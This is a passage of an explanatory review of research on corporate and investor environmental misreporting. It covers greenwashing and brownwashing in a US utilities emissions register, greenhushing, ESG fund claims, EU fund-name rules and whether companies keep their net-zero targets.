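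Non-participants may have had a better record partly because the amount of electricity they had to generate grew more slowly. According to the 2007 release, participants faced growing demand, while non-participants were smaller utilities that were not growing quickly.

The Department of Energy tightened the rules in 2006. A large emitter that wanted to "register" a reduction now had to supply company-wide data and show a company-wide cut, but it could still report a single project without registering it. The department declined to make participation compulsory because it had no legal power to do so. Budget cuts led to the programme's suspension in 2011.

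### Exaggeration and modesty on one scale

The register is useful to researchers because it recorded claims in tonnes, which they could compare with emissions in tonnes. This comes closer than any combination of ratings to measuring the gap between communication and performance. Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, used it to study 54 participating utilities from 1995 to 2003, with 396 yearly observations. Their measure was

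*X* = (*R* − *A*) / *R*,

where *R* is the reduction a utility reported and *A* is the reduction it actually made. They estimated *A* from the fuel each utility burned, using figures that companies had to file with the federal energy regulator. An officer of the company and an outside accountant had to certify these filings, and false figures could bring heavy penalties. Power plants had no practical way to capture carbon at the time, so the carbon in the fuel was a good guide to the carbon in the smoke.

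If a utility reports cutting emissions by 100,000 tonnes but really cut 80,000, it has exaggerated, and the gap is 20 percent of the reported cut. If it really cut 130,000 tonnes, the gap is −30 percent, an understatement that Kim and Lyon call brownwashing.

The average gap was 2.5 percent and the median 5.5 percent, with many utilities near zero. But the standard deviation was 54 percentage points, so some utilities greatly exaggerated their record while others greatly understated it, and a study looking only for greenwashing would have missed the second group.

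These averages seem inconsistent with the earlier finding that emissions had risen in most cases. By this formula, a utility that reports a reduction while its emissions rise must have a gap above 100 percent, so the median should have been much higher. Perhaps the two studies used different baselines for actual reductions. The study is therefore more useful for comparing utilities with one another than for estimating how much they exaggerated overall.

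### Growth and the need for permits

Kim and Lyon expected growing utilities to exaggerate because they depend more on officials' goodwill. Under the Clean Air Act, a company needs a permit before it builds a polluting plant or substantially modifies an old one. Kim and Lyon cite Decker's finding that regulators grant these permits more easily to companies that have made voluntary environmental improvements, and Innes and Sam's finding that such companies face fewer inspections. Reporting a good environmental record in a government register could therefore be worth money to a company about to expand.

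They compared each utility with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between utilities. The table gives their main estimates, converted to changes of a realistic size. The rows come from different versions of the model.

| Change in a utility's situation | Estimated change in the gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Output grows ten points faster | +2.4 |
| Output grows ten points faster, in a state with no Sierra Club members | +6.3 |
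| Output grows ten points faster, in a state with average Sierra Club membership | +2.3 |
| Deregulation, at average profits | −14.7 |
| Profits fall by $100 million, under deregulation | −1.6 |
| Profits fall by $100 million, under regulation | +1.1 |

Growing utilities exaggerated more, but the effect of growth was weaker in states where more people belonged to the Sierra Club, a large environmental group. On these estimates, the effect would disappear in a state with about 2.7 members per thousand people, compared with an average of 1.7. It was also weaker where the state's politicians voted for environmental laws more often and where officials took more enforcement action against polluters.

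Kim and Lyon put the effect of each one percent of growth at 63.2 percent with no Sierra Club members and 22.6 percent at average membership. Their summary statistics suggest that they recorded growth as a fraction, in which case those figures describe what happens when output doubles. The effect is then modest, since at average membership a one-standard-deviation difference in growth (17 points) changes the gap by about 4 points.

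Part of the link may also be arithmetic. Suppose a utility reports the same 100,000-tonne saving from a project every year, and in the first year its total emissions fall by that amount. The next year, higher demand adds 40,000 tonnes, so its actual reduction is only 60,000 tonnes. The gap between its reported and actual reductions has grown from zero to 40 percent of the reported figure, although its report is unchanged. Kim and Lyon controlled for the percentage change in each utility's emissions, which should remove some of this effect but perhaps not all of it.

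The Sierra Club result counts somewhat against this explanation, since the arithmetic should be the same in every state. It might differ, though, if states with many members also have cleaner power stations, because growth there would add less carbon. Kim and Lyon did not record which utilities were applying for permits, but they found that a utility's own growth mattered more consistently than its growth relative to comparable firms. We would expect this if permits were the reason, because an expanding utility needs a permit however fast its rivals are growing. A direct test would compare what utilities reported just before and just after officials decided on a permit application.

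### Deregulation and the shareholder as audience

Kim and Lyon argue that a company might hide a real environmental achievement because shareholders may see it as a waste of their money. They cite studies in which American companies' share prices fell by about 1 percent when the companies announced voluntary emission cuts.

Utilities offer a good test because deregulation during the study made shareholders matter more to many of them, relative to regulators. In a regulated state, officials decide what return a utility may earn on its investments, so its shareholders are fairly safe and its regulators matter most. Deregulation removes that protection. Of the 54 utilities, 22 operated in at least one state that deregulated, including California, New York and Texas. Utilities understated their reductions more after deregulation, especially if their profits were low. At zero profit, deregulation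 lowered the gap by about 19 points. The effect shrank as profits rose, and would have vanished at about $720 million a year, far above the average of $166 million.

Under regulation, lower profits were instead associated with slightly more exaggeration. The direction of misreporting linked to lower profits therefore depended on whether regulators or shareholders had more power over the company. This reversal is the best support for Kim and Lyon's theory, which Lyon summarized in the University of Michigan's *Brownwashing* as "companies communicate based on who's watching them most closely."

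State governments imposed deregulation, so this evidence is stronger than a comparison of utilities that chose their own circumstances. But deregulation changed more than the balance between shareholders and officials. If a utility sold power stations when its state opened the market, its own emissions would have fallen without any project to report, and it would have seemed to be playing down its record. Kim and Lyon controlled for output growth and mergers, which should help, but they did not control directly for plant sales.

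They also expected outside scrutiny to reduce understatement, just as it reduced exaggeration. The results are consistent with this but fragile. When they added Sierra Club membership to this part of the model, the estimated effect of profits under deregulation became about seven times as large. Such a jump is common when two variables are highly correlated, as these were, because the model cannot reliably separate their effects.

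Even with all its control variables, the model explains less than a fifth of the variation in the gap. It shows that a company's circumstances can lead it to exaggerate or understate its record, but it would poorly predict what any one utility will report. Kim and Lyon expect the same pattern in other polluting industries, since expansion usually requires permits there too. The effect of deregulation may be less general, because regulators set profits in few other industries.

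### Saying nothing

A utility that cuts its emissions by 130,000 tonnes but reports a cut of 100,000 is brownwashing, because it makes its record look worse than it is. If it said nothing about the cut, it would be greenhushing. Kim and Lyon could study only utilities that had joined the register, so they could not measure greenhushing. They suspect they missed some firms that played down their records, since the utilities that stayed out were reducing their emissions without reporting it.

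Companies' silence about their environmental record is hard to study because researchers have to find achievements that the companies have not publicised. Font, Elgammal and Lamond (2016), in *Greenhushing*, did this by comparing the websites of 31 small tourism businesses in the Peak District, an English national park, with the environmental practices the businesses had described to auditors for a local quality mark. The businesses mentioned only 30 percent of these practices on their websites, and only one business mentioned climate change there.

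The businesses thought that customers on holiday did not want to feel guilty. They also worried that guests would doubt their competence or see green claims as hypocritical. When they mentioned a green practice, they tended to present it as a benefit to the guest. For example, a restaurant's website can promote local food because guests trust its origin, without mentioning that the food travelled a shorter distance. The website then discloses the practice but leaves out the environmental reason for it.

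The 30 percent figure does not necessarily mean that the businesses were strategically silent, because a small business has limited space on its website and will not mention every low-energy bulb. The figure also may not apply to other businesses, since all 31 were in one area and had chosen to have their practices audited. The interviews are stronger evidence because the owners and managers explained their choices.

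Larger companies can have a different reason to keep quiet. Carlos and Lewis (2017), in *Strategic Silence*, followed members of the Dow Jones Sustainability Index. Companies became less likely to publicise their membership when a threat to their reputation directly contradicted what membership implied. A company accused of polluting, for instance, would invite ridicule by announcing its place in an index of sustainable firms.

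This fear of looking hypocritical was stronger among companies with better environmental reputations, and where the audience understood and valued the index more. The finding fits Lyon and Maxwell's model, in which penalties for greenwashing lead greener firms to stay silent. In a summary for the LSE Business Review, Carlos and Lewis warn that efforts to hold companies to account could stifle the practices that activists want to encourage.

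Their result does not show that every silent member was hiding good work. A company that stops advertising its membership after a pollution scandal may be withdrawing a claim it no longer deserves. Researchers cannot tell such a correction from greenhushing unless they also measure the company's emissions.

Falchi, Grolleau and Mzoughi (2022), in *Why companies might under-communicate their efforts for sustainable development*, add some less calculating reasons for firms to keep quiet. Managers may not realise that anyone would care, or may value the work for its own sake. Small firms often find it relatively expensive to publicise their efforts. Other firms fear that customers will expect a greener product to be worse, which may be why some winemakers pay for organic certification and then leave it off the label. Their review relies mostly on examples, so it cannot show which reason is most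 common.

A genuinely green firm that keeps quiet about its record can harm customers and competitors. Falchi and colleagues point out that customers who want a green product may buy from a greenwasher instead, and that competitors cannot copy an improvement they don't know about.

### The retreat from public climate claims

If companies speak to whichever audience has most power over them, they should become quieter when investors or politicians turn against environmental goals. *Greenhush and Greenwash* (Hilton, 2025) models part of this idea. A firm chooses between a certified green claim, an uncertified one and silence, and investors who favour green production lower a green firm's costs if it makes a claim. If the claim would not change customers' decisions, a green firm stays silent whenever the claim costs more than the investors' support is worth.

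In this model, investors can withhold support from a firm but can't punish it for making green claims. Silence would be even more attractive if investors did punish such claims, or if politicians threatened to withdraw public money over them. Hilton notes growing opposition to ESG in the United States, including calls for institutions to withdraw from it, and gives two examples that the Washington Post reported in 2023. The asset manager BlackRock removed a commitment to net-zero emissions from its sustainable investing webpage, and the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev stopped advertising its environmental goals.

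Hilton also cites a 2022 survey by South Pole, a sustainability consultancy, in which nearly a quarter of more than 1,200 executives did not plan to publicise their net-zero targets beyond the minimum. The survey recorded what executives intended, not what their companies later published, and it was too early to capture any effect of more recent politics. Nieto-Garcia, Acuti and Khan (2025), in *‘Greenhushing’ is a trend that leaves businesses downplaying their environmental wins*, treat greenhushing as a growing problem. To measure that growth, researchers would need to count the same companies' climate statements each year, preferably in official filings, which are easier to compare than advertisements.

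Even a steep fall in that count could have several explanations. A company that deletes its climate page may be quietly continuing its climate work, may have abandoned the work or the target behind it, or may never have done much and now sees no benefit in pretending. Only the first is greenhushing. Kim and Lyon could identify understatement because they had certified fuel records to compare with each report, and a study of the current retreat would need emissions data of similar quality.

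## Do investors push companies and funds to greenwash?

After deregulation, the utilities that Kim and Lyon studied understated their emission cuts, apparently because shareholders might have thought the cuts a waste of money. Investors who want green companies should have the opposite effect. If they accept a lower return from companies with good environmental ratings, those companies can raise money more cheaply, which gives a company with a poor record a reason to seek a better rating, honestly or not. Many of these investors pay fund managers to choose companies for them, and the managers can exaggerate too. The evidence is better for fund managers than for companies, because researchers can compare a fund's promises with the shares it owns.

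### How green investors can encourage exaggeration

*Can Investors Curb Greenwashing?* (Cartellier, Tankov and Zerbib, 2024) models investors who cannot see how green a company is, only its score from a rating agency. The company can raise its score quickly by making green claims or gradually by becoming cleaner. Empty claims raise the score only temporarily, because the agency keeps correcting it and occasional controversies expose part of the error.

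In the model, the return that investors require from a company is

ordinary compensation for risk − *βE* + *αM*.

*E* is the company's score and *β* (beta) is how much investors care about it. *M* is a running record of the errors that controversies have exposed, in which older errors count for less, and *α* (alpha) is how heavily investors punish those errors. Each company chooses how much to talk and how much to improve, minimising the combined cost of talking, improving and raising money.

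A company greenwashes if

*k* > (*a* + *bλ*) / *δ*,

where *k* is the cost of improvement relative to the cost of talk. On the right, *a* is the speed at which the agency corrects the score, *λ* (lambda) is how often controversies occur, *b* is the average share of the error that each one exposes, and *δ* (delta) is how heavily the company discounts the future.

Suppose the agency corrects errors at a rate of 20 percent a year, a controversy exposes half the remaining error every five years on average, and the company discounts the future at 10 percent a year. The right-hand side is then (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.1 = 3. If investors do not punish errors, one unit of real improvement is worth three times as much to the company as one unit of talk, because the improvement has a lasting effect on the score. The company will still greenwash if improvement costs more than three times as much as talk.

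Neither *β* nor *α* appears in this condition, so as long as investors care about the score at all, their preferences affect how much a company greenwashes but not whether it does. The table continues the example for a company whose improvement costs ten times as much as talk and whose score is currently accurate. It assumes the record of past errors fades by 10 percent a year. The units are arbitrary.

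| Investors' concern (*β*) | Penalty (*α*) | Talk | Real improvement | Greenwashing (talk minus improvement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 5.00 | 1.50 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.10 | 1.69 | 1.41 |

In this model, green investors push companies both to greenwash and to become cleaner. When investors care twice as much, the company does twice as much of both. Adding the penalty cuts greenwashing by 60 percent and makes the company slightly cleaner still.

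Investors can punish only the errors that somebody exposes, so the penalty works better when journalists and activists uncover more of them. But after a controversy brings a company's score back towards the truth, the company greenwashes more to raise it again. Cartellier and colleagues see a similar pattern in work by Duchin, Gao and Xu, who found that companies sold polluting plants to owners under weaker environmental pressure, without any fall in total pollution.

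The effect of investors' concern for the environment depends largely on whether they can identify the companies that mislead them. In a rival model by Chen, which Cartellier and colleagues discuss, greenwashing hurts honest and dishonest companies alike, and the more investors care about the environment, the less they help it.

### What companies do in practice

Cartellier and colleagues tested whether companies talk more when their scores fall and less when their scores rise. They tested this narrower prediction because they lacked good enough data on companies' real improvements to test for greenwashing itself. They used monthly scores for 3,769 companies from December 2015 to December 2022, supplied by Covalence, a data provider that builds its scores from published news. To estimate how much a company was communicating, they took its environmental reputation score, removed the part that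 controversies explained, and measured how the rest changed each month.

Average communication was positive in 98.8 percent of months. It also moved in the opposite direction to the score, as predicted, and more strongly among greener companies. But a company's reputation in the news is only a rough measure of what the company itself says, and that reputation could improve because of real progress or friendlier coverage. The test also did not compare companies whose investors cared more about the environment with those whose investors cared less. The results fit the model's account of how companies manage their scores, but they are not evidence that green investors are the reason companies do so.

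Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki found that members of flagship share indices had wider gaps under one rating but not under a second, so the finding isn't reliable evidence of investor pressure.

Some evidence suggests that investors restrain companies instead. Cartellier and colleagues cite Bingler, Kraus and co-authors, who found that companies made fewer empty climate statements when investors engaged with them through climate initiatives. Share prices also seem to fall when greenwashing is exposed. Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues (2024), in *Greenwashing*, found an average abnormal return of −0.63 percent, which they interpret as investors' disapproval of deceptive environmental claims. That would cost a company worth $10 billion about $63 million. The loss was larger in countries with stronger environmental values.

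These findings are compatible with the model because investors can influence a company in two ways. A fund that buys shares in any company with a high rating rewards green claims, whereas a shareholder who questions managers about their climate plans makes such claims riskier. The same institution may do both, for instance if one department runs index funds and another meets companies. To judge whether institutions encourage or deter greenwashing, we therefore need to know what they do with their shares, not just how much of a company they own.

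### Do investors keep their own promises?

An institution can publicly promise to consider ESG by signing the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), which large investors launched in 2006 with support from the United Nations. By the end of 2021, the PRI had nearly 4,000 signatories, with more than $120 trillion under management. Signatories pay an annual fee, report on their activities, and accept six principles, the first of which is to incorporate ESG issues into investment decisions. The principles do not explicitly require anyone to buy or sell particular shares, and the PRI did not expel anyone for failing its minimum requirements until 2020.

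Three studies examine what signatories did before those first expulsions:

- Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues (2022), in *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?*, compared 684 signatories with other institutions around the world from 2003 to 2017. They scored each portfolio by averaging three agencies' ESG ratings of the companies in it.
- Kim and Yoon (2021), in *Analyzing Active Managers’ Commitment to ESG*, followed 448 American mutual funds for about six quarters before and after their managers signed. All were active funds, whose managers pick shares rather than copy an index.
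- Liang, Sun and Teo (2022), in *Responsible Hedge Funds*, studied 11,387 hedge funds from 2006 to 2019. Hedge funds disclose less than mutual funds and face lighter regulation, so their managers have more room to mislead investors.

| Who signed | Money attracted | ESG ratings of the portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions outside the US (Gibson Brandon and colleagues) | No similar gain to that in the US | Higher than non-signatories' by 13% of a standard deviation; rose after signing |
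| US institutions (Gibson Brandon and colleagues) | Inflows rose by 9% of a standard deviation after signing | At best similar to non-signatories'; no rise after signing |
| Active US mutual funds (Kim and Yoon) | Inflows rose by 4.9% of assets per quarter | No improvement |
| Hedge funds (Liang and colleagues) | 19.7% more inflows a year than non-signatories | Varied, but the lowest-rated third of signatories attracted as much money as the highest-rated third |

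Signing therefore cost American fund managers little and brought in money whether or not they changed their holdings. The hedge fund result is the most informative because it suggests that clients rewarded the signature without checking the portfolio. Most of the low-rated signatories used ESG language on their websites.

Gibson Brandon and colleagues also found that American institutions were more likely to sign after a period of poor returns, when they presumably needed new clients. In a 2018 poll that Liang and colleagues cite, 65 percent of hedge fund investors expected ESG to become more important, but only 37 percent of managers did. A manager who thinks ESG is a fad therefore has a reason to sign without changing how they invest. In the three years after signing, hedge fund firms earned about $4 million more a year in fees than comparable firms that didn't sign.

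The low-rated signatories also earned 7.72 percentage points a year less, after adjustment for risk, than low-rated funds that had not signed. Among highly rated funds, the difference between signatories and non-signatories was only 0.54 points and not statistically significant, so the cost of avoiding dirty companies does not explain the shortfall. The low-rated signatories were also more likely to report regulatory violations and to show suspicious patterns in their returns, such as unusually few small losses. Liang and colleagues conclude that managers who sign opportunistically tend to serve their clients badly in other ways.

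The 4.9 percent figure for mutual funds may be too high. Kim and Yoon concede that their design is weaker than Hartzmark and Sussman's. Hartzmark and Sussman found that funds with the best sustainability rating from Morningstar, a fund data company, attracted only about 1.1 percent more per quarter than those with the worst. Investment firms decide whether to sign, so the 448 funds represent only 86 decisions. If firms signed as part of a wider marketing campaign, the campaign may have attracted some of the money.

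### Why American signatories did worse

Outside the US, signatories kept their promise to some extent, but the effect was small. An advantage of 13 percent of a standard deviation would move an average investor from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. In the worldwide sample, signatories had better social and governance ratings than other institutions, but not better environmental ratings. American signatories that reported not using ESG to choose shares scored 26 percent of a standard deviation below non-signatories, at about the 40th percentile.

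Gibson Brandon and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference between countries. The first is that only American institutions attracted more money by signing. This fits a simple explanation, that insincere managers will sign if it brings in clients, so those who sign are more likely to mean it where it doesn't.

Another possible reason is that American law left managers unsure whether their duty to clients allowed them to consider ESG. In 2013, the UK Law Commission clarified that British managers could do so, and British signatories' portfolios then improved relative to British non-signatories'. That is only one legal change in one country, but it suggests that some signatories were cautious rather than insincere. The third reason is that responsible investment was newer in the US. Signatories' portfolios had better ratings in regions where signatories managed a larger share of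 the money, perhaps because clients and competitors there expected more.

Closer oversight also seems to help. Several countries adopted stewardship codes at different times. These codes press fund managers to be open and to reduce conflicts of interest. Liang and colleagues found that the ESG ratings of signatory hedge funds' portfolios rose in the three months after a country adopted a code, and that the funds' returns caught up somewhat with those of other funds. This is better evidence than comparing signatories with non-signatories, because the managers did not choose when their country would adopt a code.

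### Could the funds be improving dirty companies?

A portfolio full of poorly rated companies is not always a sign of hypocrisy. A fund might buy shares in a polluter in order to press its managers to clean up, and that could do more for the environment than buying shares in a company that is already clean. All three studies looked for signs of this:

- American signatories reported less engagement with companies than signatories elsewhere, and the portfolios of those that did report it had no better ratings in later years.
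- Companies that the mutual funds held for two years after signing did not improve their ESG ratings, and the funds voted with management more often than before.
- The low-rated hedge fund signatories were no more likely than others to improve the ratings of their companies or to vote on ESG proposals.

Kim and Yoon acknowledge that they could not observe private conversations between funds and companies. Such conversations might also take longer than two years to affect a rating. Even so, if engagement explained most of the low ratings, at least one of the studies should have found some evidence of it.

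### What do ESG funds own?

The PRI studies assess investors by ESG ratings, which may not reflect how companies behave. *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2022) uses companies' legal and emissions records instead. It compares 147 American mutual funds that described themselves as ESG funds between 2010 and 2018 with 2,428 ordinary funds from the same financial institutions in the same years.

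The companies in the ESG funds had broken labour and environmental laws more often, paid more in fines, and emitted more carbon per dollar of revenue. Yet they had higher ESG ratings and were more likely to publish their emissions. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that the ratings tracked how much companies disclosed but not how much they emitted or how well they obeyed the law. The ESG funds charged higher fees and appeared to earn lower returns.

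An ESG fund manager could therefore choose highly rated companies in good faith and still end up with worse polluters. This resembles the model by Cartellier and colleagues, in which investors reward a score that companies can raise by communicating. By relying on ratings, the funds would reward companies for disclosure, although Raghunandan and Rajgopal did not test whether companies disclosed more to attract the funds.

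Some ESG funds may never have promised to choose virtuous companies, and may use ESG data only to avoid financial risks such as a future carbon tax. Such a fund could sensibly invest in a polluter that is well prepared for the tax. Raghunandan and Rajgopal accept that this may explain part of their result. But they read the prospectuses of the 25 largest funds and found that 22 gave ESG issues as a reason to buy or avoid shares without mentioning financial consequences. They also looked for evidence that the funds improved the companies they owned and found none.

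### When Europe restricted green fund names

Changing a fund's name is even easier than signing the PRI. Between 2018 and 2024, 1,834 EU funds added a term such as "ESG", "green" or "sustainable" to their names, according to ESMA's *Fund names* (2025). In a later presentation, ESMA (2026) estimated that adding such a term increased a fund's inflows by 9 percent, or by 16 percent if the term was environmental.

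The larger effect of environmental words suggests that investors respond to the name itself. But a name change is not necessarily greenwashing, because some funds also changed what they owned. ESMA cites one study that found managers increasingly improved their funds' ESG performance after a name change, and earlier work that found portfolios did not always change with the name.

In May 2024, ESMA published guidelines on when such names are misleading. A fund with an ESG term in its name must use at least 80 percent of its investments to meet its stated ESG goals. It must also exclude tobacco growers and producers, makers of controversial weapons, and companies that violate certain international standards. Funds that call themselves sustainable face further limits on fossil fuels and must invest "meaningfully" in sustainable assets. Existing funds had until 21 May 2025 to comply.

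By mid-May 2025, managers had renamed at least 880 of the 4,570 funds covered by the guidelines, according to Morningstar Sustainalytics' *ESMA fund naming guidelines* (2025). Of these, 508 had dropped their ESG terms, 304 had replaced one ESG term with another, and 68 had added one.

ESMA later examined nearly 1,000 shareholder notices from the EU's 25 largest fund managers. Of the funds that reacted to the guidelines, 64 percent changed their names and 56 percent changed their investment policies, according to Agence Europe's *Guidelines on fund names have helped reduce greenwashing, ESMA concludes in report*. At least a fifth therefore did both. The policy changes mostly added fossil fuel exclusions, and the more committed funds made their portfolios greener faster than other funds.

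The guidelines thus reduced the gap between claims and holdings by changing both, though a fund that drops "ESG" from its name and keeps the same shares has only a more accurate name, not greener investments. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA TRV risk analysis* (2025) notes that most of the name changes removed all ESG terms, but that half of these funds adopted alternative wording. If investors take the new words to mean much the same as the old ones, those funds can keep the commercial benefit of a green name without meeting the standard for it.

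That benefit may also have shrunk. ESMA's estimate of the effect on inflows covers name changes from 2016 to 2024, a period that includes the boom in ESG investing. A small but growing number of funds had been removing ESG words since mid-2022, two years before the guidelines appeared. Managers who add these words to attract money can be expected to drop them once the words stop attracting it, so a fall in green fund names after 2024 would not by itself show that the guidelines worked.

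## Why do companies announce distant climate targets, and do they keep them?

It is harder to check a company's promise to reach net-zero emissions by 2050 than to check whether a fund's name matches the shares it owns today, because the company cannot break its promise until 2050. Such promises have spread quickly. *Corporate Net Zero Targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) followed nearly 2,000 large companies, mostly in high-emission industries. The number with a long-term net-zero commitment rose from 34 in 2019 to 1,276 in 2024. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (Net Zero Tracker, 2025) found net-zero targets at 63 percent of the listed companies in the Tracker's database, which is run by NewClimate Institute (a German think tank), Oxford Net Zero, the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit and the Data-Driven EnviroLab.

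### Why a distant target is cheap

A pledge improves a company's image immediately, but the company can delay the emission cuts. In terms of the greenwashing gap, *C* rises now, but *P* doesn't have to match it until the target year.

A distant deadline also makes the penalty for missing it matter less today. Suppose a company expects to lose $100 million in business if it misses a target, and discounts the future at 10 percent a year. In 2026, that loss is equivalent to about $68 million if the target is set for 2030, but only about $10 million if it is set for 2050. The managers who made the promise may care even less, since most of them will have left by 2050.

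The rewards for announcing a distant target come sooner than its deadline. Bauer, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Corporate Green Pledges*, used language models to identify American companies' pledges in news articles, and found that share prices rose when companies announced them. Companies may also hope to prevent new regulation. Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape*, note that the Edison Electric Institute, the American utilities' trade association, argued in the 1990s that its members' voluntary goals made new rules unnecessary.

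A company that sets a distant target and then does little may still be sincere. Dietz and Hastreiter point out that it may be waiting for cheaper technology, or for governments to show that they are serious about climate policy. Some companies write such conditions into the pledge. Constellation Energy promises carbon-free electricity by 2040 "subject to policy support and technology advancements", so it could miss the date and still say it had kept its word.

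Waiting to cut emissions harms the climate even if the company meets its target, because warming depends on total emissions over time. Take two companies that each emit 100,000 tonnes a year and both keep a promise to reach zero in 25 years. The one that cuts steadily from the start will emit 1.25 million tonnes over that period, while the one that changes nothing for 20 years and then cuts steadily to zero in the last five will emit 2.25 million.

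### What makes a target checkable

Outsiders can judge a target by some of its features long before the final date. The table lists five of these features for the 2030 target of Shein, the online fashion company. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which CDP founded with the UN Global Compact and two environmental organisations, approved this target in May 2025. Details of Shein's plans come from NewClimate Institute's *To make progress on climate we need to hold companies to account* (2025).

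| Feature | Why it helps | Shein's 2030 target |
|---|---|---|
| A near deadline | Outsiders soon learn whether the company is on course | Yes, on the way to a 2050 target |
| Coverage of Scope 3 | The company cannot succeed by moving emissions to suppliers | Largely, because SBTi requires a supply-chain target from companies like Shein |
| Limits on offsets | The company has to cut its own emissions instead of paying others to cut theirs | Yes, because SBTi does not count offsets towards near-term targets |
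| A plan with spending or concrete steps | Outsiders can see whether work has started | Weak, because Shein has promised renewable energy only for its own operations, and 95 percent of its emissions come from its value chain |
| Outside validation | Somebody has compared the target with a published standard | Yes, by SBTi |

Shein does well on four of the five, yet NewClimate Institute calculates that the target would let its emissions more than double between 2021 and 2030. A target can be easy to check and still require very little. By contrast, the fashion company H&M has promised to cut its emissions by 56 percent by 2030 and to obtain renewable electricity for its whole supply chain, and has published detailed data on the energy its suppliers use. Both companies have the same SBTi approval.

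A target's base year matters as much as its percentage. If a company emitted 120,000 tonnes in its base year and emits 100,000 now, a promised cut of 20 percent from the base year means reaching 96,000 tonnes, only 4 percent below today's level. In *Firm Commitments*, Bolton and Kacperczyk (2021) compared companies' base years with the two years before and the two years after, and found that companies tended to choose years when their emissions were high. The tendency was stronger among heavy emitters. Some base years may be high for innocent reasons, but the companies already knew their emissions for all five years when they chose.

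Aldy and colleagues collected targets from the published reports of 2,986 listed American companies and found that more than 85 percent of those with long-term net-zero targets also had interim ones. Companies are less clear about offsets. According to Net Zero Tracker's *Intent to integrity* (2025), a third of companies plan to rely on nature-based carbon removal, such as planting forests, but only 4 percent have a clear, separate target for removals. Without such a target, outsiders cannot tell how much of its emissions a company intends to cut and how much it intends to offset.

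The *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor*, which NewClimate Institute produces with the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, examines fewer companies in more depth. Its 2025 edition assessed the climate strategies of 20 very large companies in technology, fashion, food and car-making. None received even a middling grade, according to Carbon Market Watch's *No corporation gets top marks for its climate strategy* (2025). The Monitor compares companies with what is needed to limit warming to 1.5°C, a demanding standard, so a company can get a poor grade without having misled anybody. Results for 20 very large companies are also weak evidence about the typical company with a target.

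### What happened when targets came due

Expired targets are the most direct evidence of whether companies keep their promises. Jiang, Kim and Lu studied them in *Nature Climate Change* in 2025, using data that 1,041 companies had given CDP about targets for 2020. *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) reports the results, and the first row of this table is calculated from them by subtraction.

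| What the company reported | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It met the target | about 633 | 61% |
| It missed the target | 88 | 8% |
| Nothing more about the target, or a later date | 320 | 31% |

Finnair belongs to the last group. In 2017 the airline promised to cut the intensity of its carbon emissions by about 17 percent between 2013 and 2020. Its financial statements for 2020 omitted this target but included two new ones, for 2025 and 2045.

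Of the 320 companies whose targets disappeared, 117 had promised to cut their absolute emissions, and the researchers estimated that 63 percent of these would have failed. If the same share of all 320 failed, about 28 percent of the 1,041 companies missed their targets, rather than the 8 percent that admitted it. The true figure may be higher, since the companies had chosen to answer CDP's questionnaire and the pandemic made it unusually easy to have low emissions in 2020.

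Even so, most companies with 2020 targets probably met them. But these targets were mostly modest and short-term, and cutting emissions by a fifth in a few years is weak evidence that a company will eliminate them by 2050.

The failures received little news coverage. Jiang, Kim and Lu searched two business news databases for the 88 companies that admitted missing their targets and found coverage of the failure for only three. This is partly because newspapers pay little attention to corporate targets of any kind. Aldy and colleagues used a language model to search the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and *Barron's* for climate coverage of the companies in their database. It found articles about 374 companies but identified emission targets at only 27 of them, while another 301 had disclosed targets in their own reports.

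Investors do not seem to watch these targets closely either. According to Columbia News Service, they compare a company's profits with forecasts but do not similarly demand accurate predictions of its emissions. If a company gains from announcing a target and loses nothing by missing it, the $100 million penalty in the earlier example is too high, and even a 2030 target costs the company little.

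In Aldy and colleagues' database, 83 percent of companies with a target had revised at least one before its deadline. About 42 percent of the revisions made the target less ambitious, 15 percent made it more ambitious, and the rest left its ambition unchanged. Some companies miss a target and then announce a more ambitious one. By Aldy and colleagues' calculations, the utility Xcel Energy missed a target for 2012 and another for 2017. In 2018 it promised to cut its emissions by 80 percent by 2030.

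Lowering a target can be an honest response to bad news, and keeping an impossible one misleads people more. But frequent revisions make failure harder to spot, because critics have to remember the earlier targets.

### Do emissions fall after a company commits?

Bolton and Kacperczyk studied 17,385 listed companies around the world from 2011 to 2019. Of these, 1,957 had reported targets to CDP and 455 had joined SBTi. Within an industry, companies with lower emissions were more likely to commit. Companies with higher emissions also promised smaller cuts per year.

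Between 2011 and 2019, the average promised cut grew from 18.5 percent to about 30 percent, but the furthest target year moved from roughly five years away to more than eleven, so companies were promising smaller cuts per year.

Companies that committed to targets reduced their direct emissions in the following year, compared with companies of similar size in the same industry. Three years later the difference had largely disappeared. Companies with later target dates made smaller cuts, as we would expect if distant promises bind companies less. Emissions across all listed companies barely changed. The published version of *Firm Commitments* likewise concludes that the campaigns for voluntary targets attracted willing companies but met more resistance from those that most needed to cut emissions.

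Dietz and Hastreiter matched companies that adopted a long-term net-zero target with similar companies that had not yet done so, and compared how their emissions changed. They found no statistically significant difference up to four years after adoption. Most of their estimates suggested lower emissions, but they were too imprecise to distinguish a modest cut from none.

Some of this uncertainty may come from the emissions data, since both studies relied on Trucost, whose estimates can miss real improvements. Dietz and Hastreiter also had better data for about 200 companies, which measured emissions per unit of physical output, such as a tonne of steel. Emissions fell more clearly in this group, but the trend at companies that adopted targets was already different before they adopted them.

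Companies that made their pledges in 2020 did cut emissions significantly. This may be because they had more time than later adopters, or because they were more committed, since by 2022 large companies were expected to have a net-zero target. Adopters also improved their climate planning, for instance by testing their strategy against different climate scenarios, but this improvement often began the year before the announcement, so the pledge seems to have been part of a change already under way.

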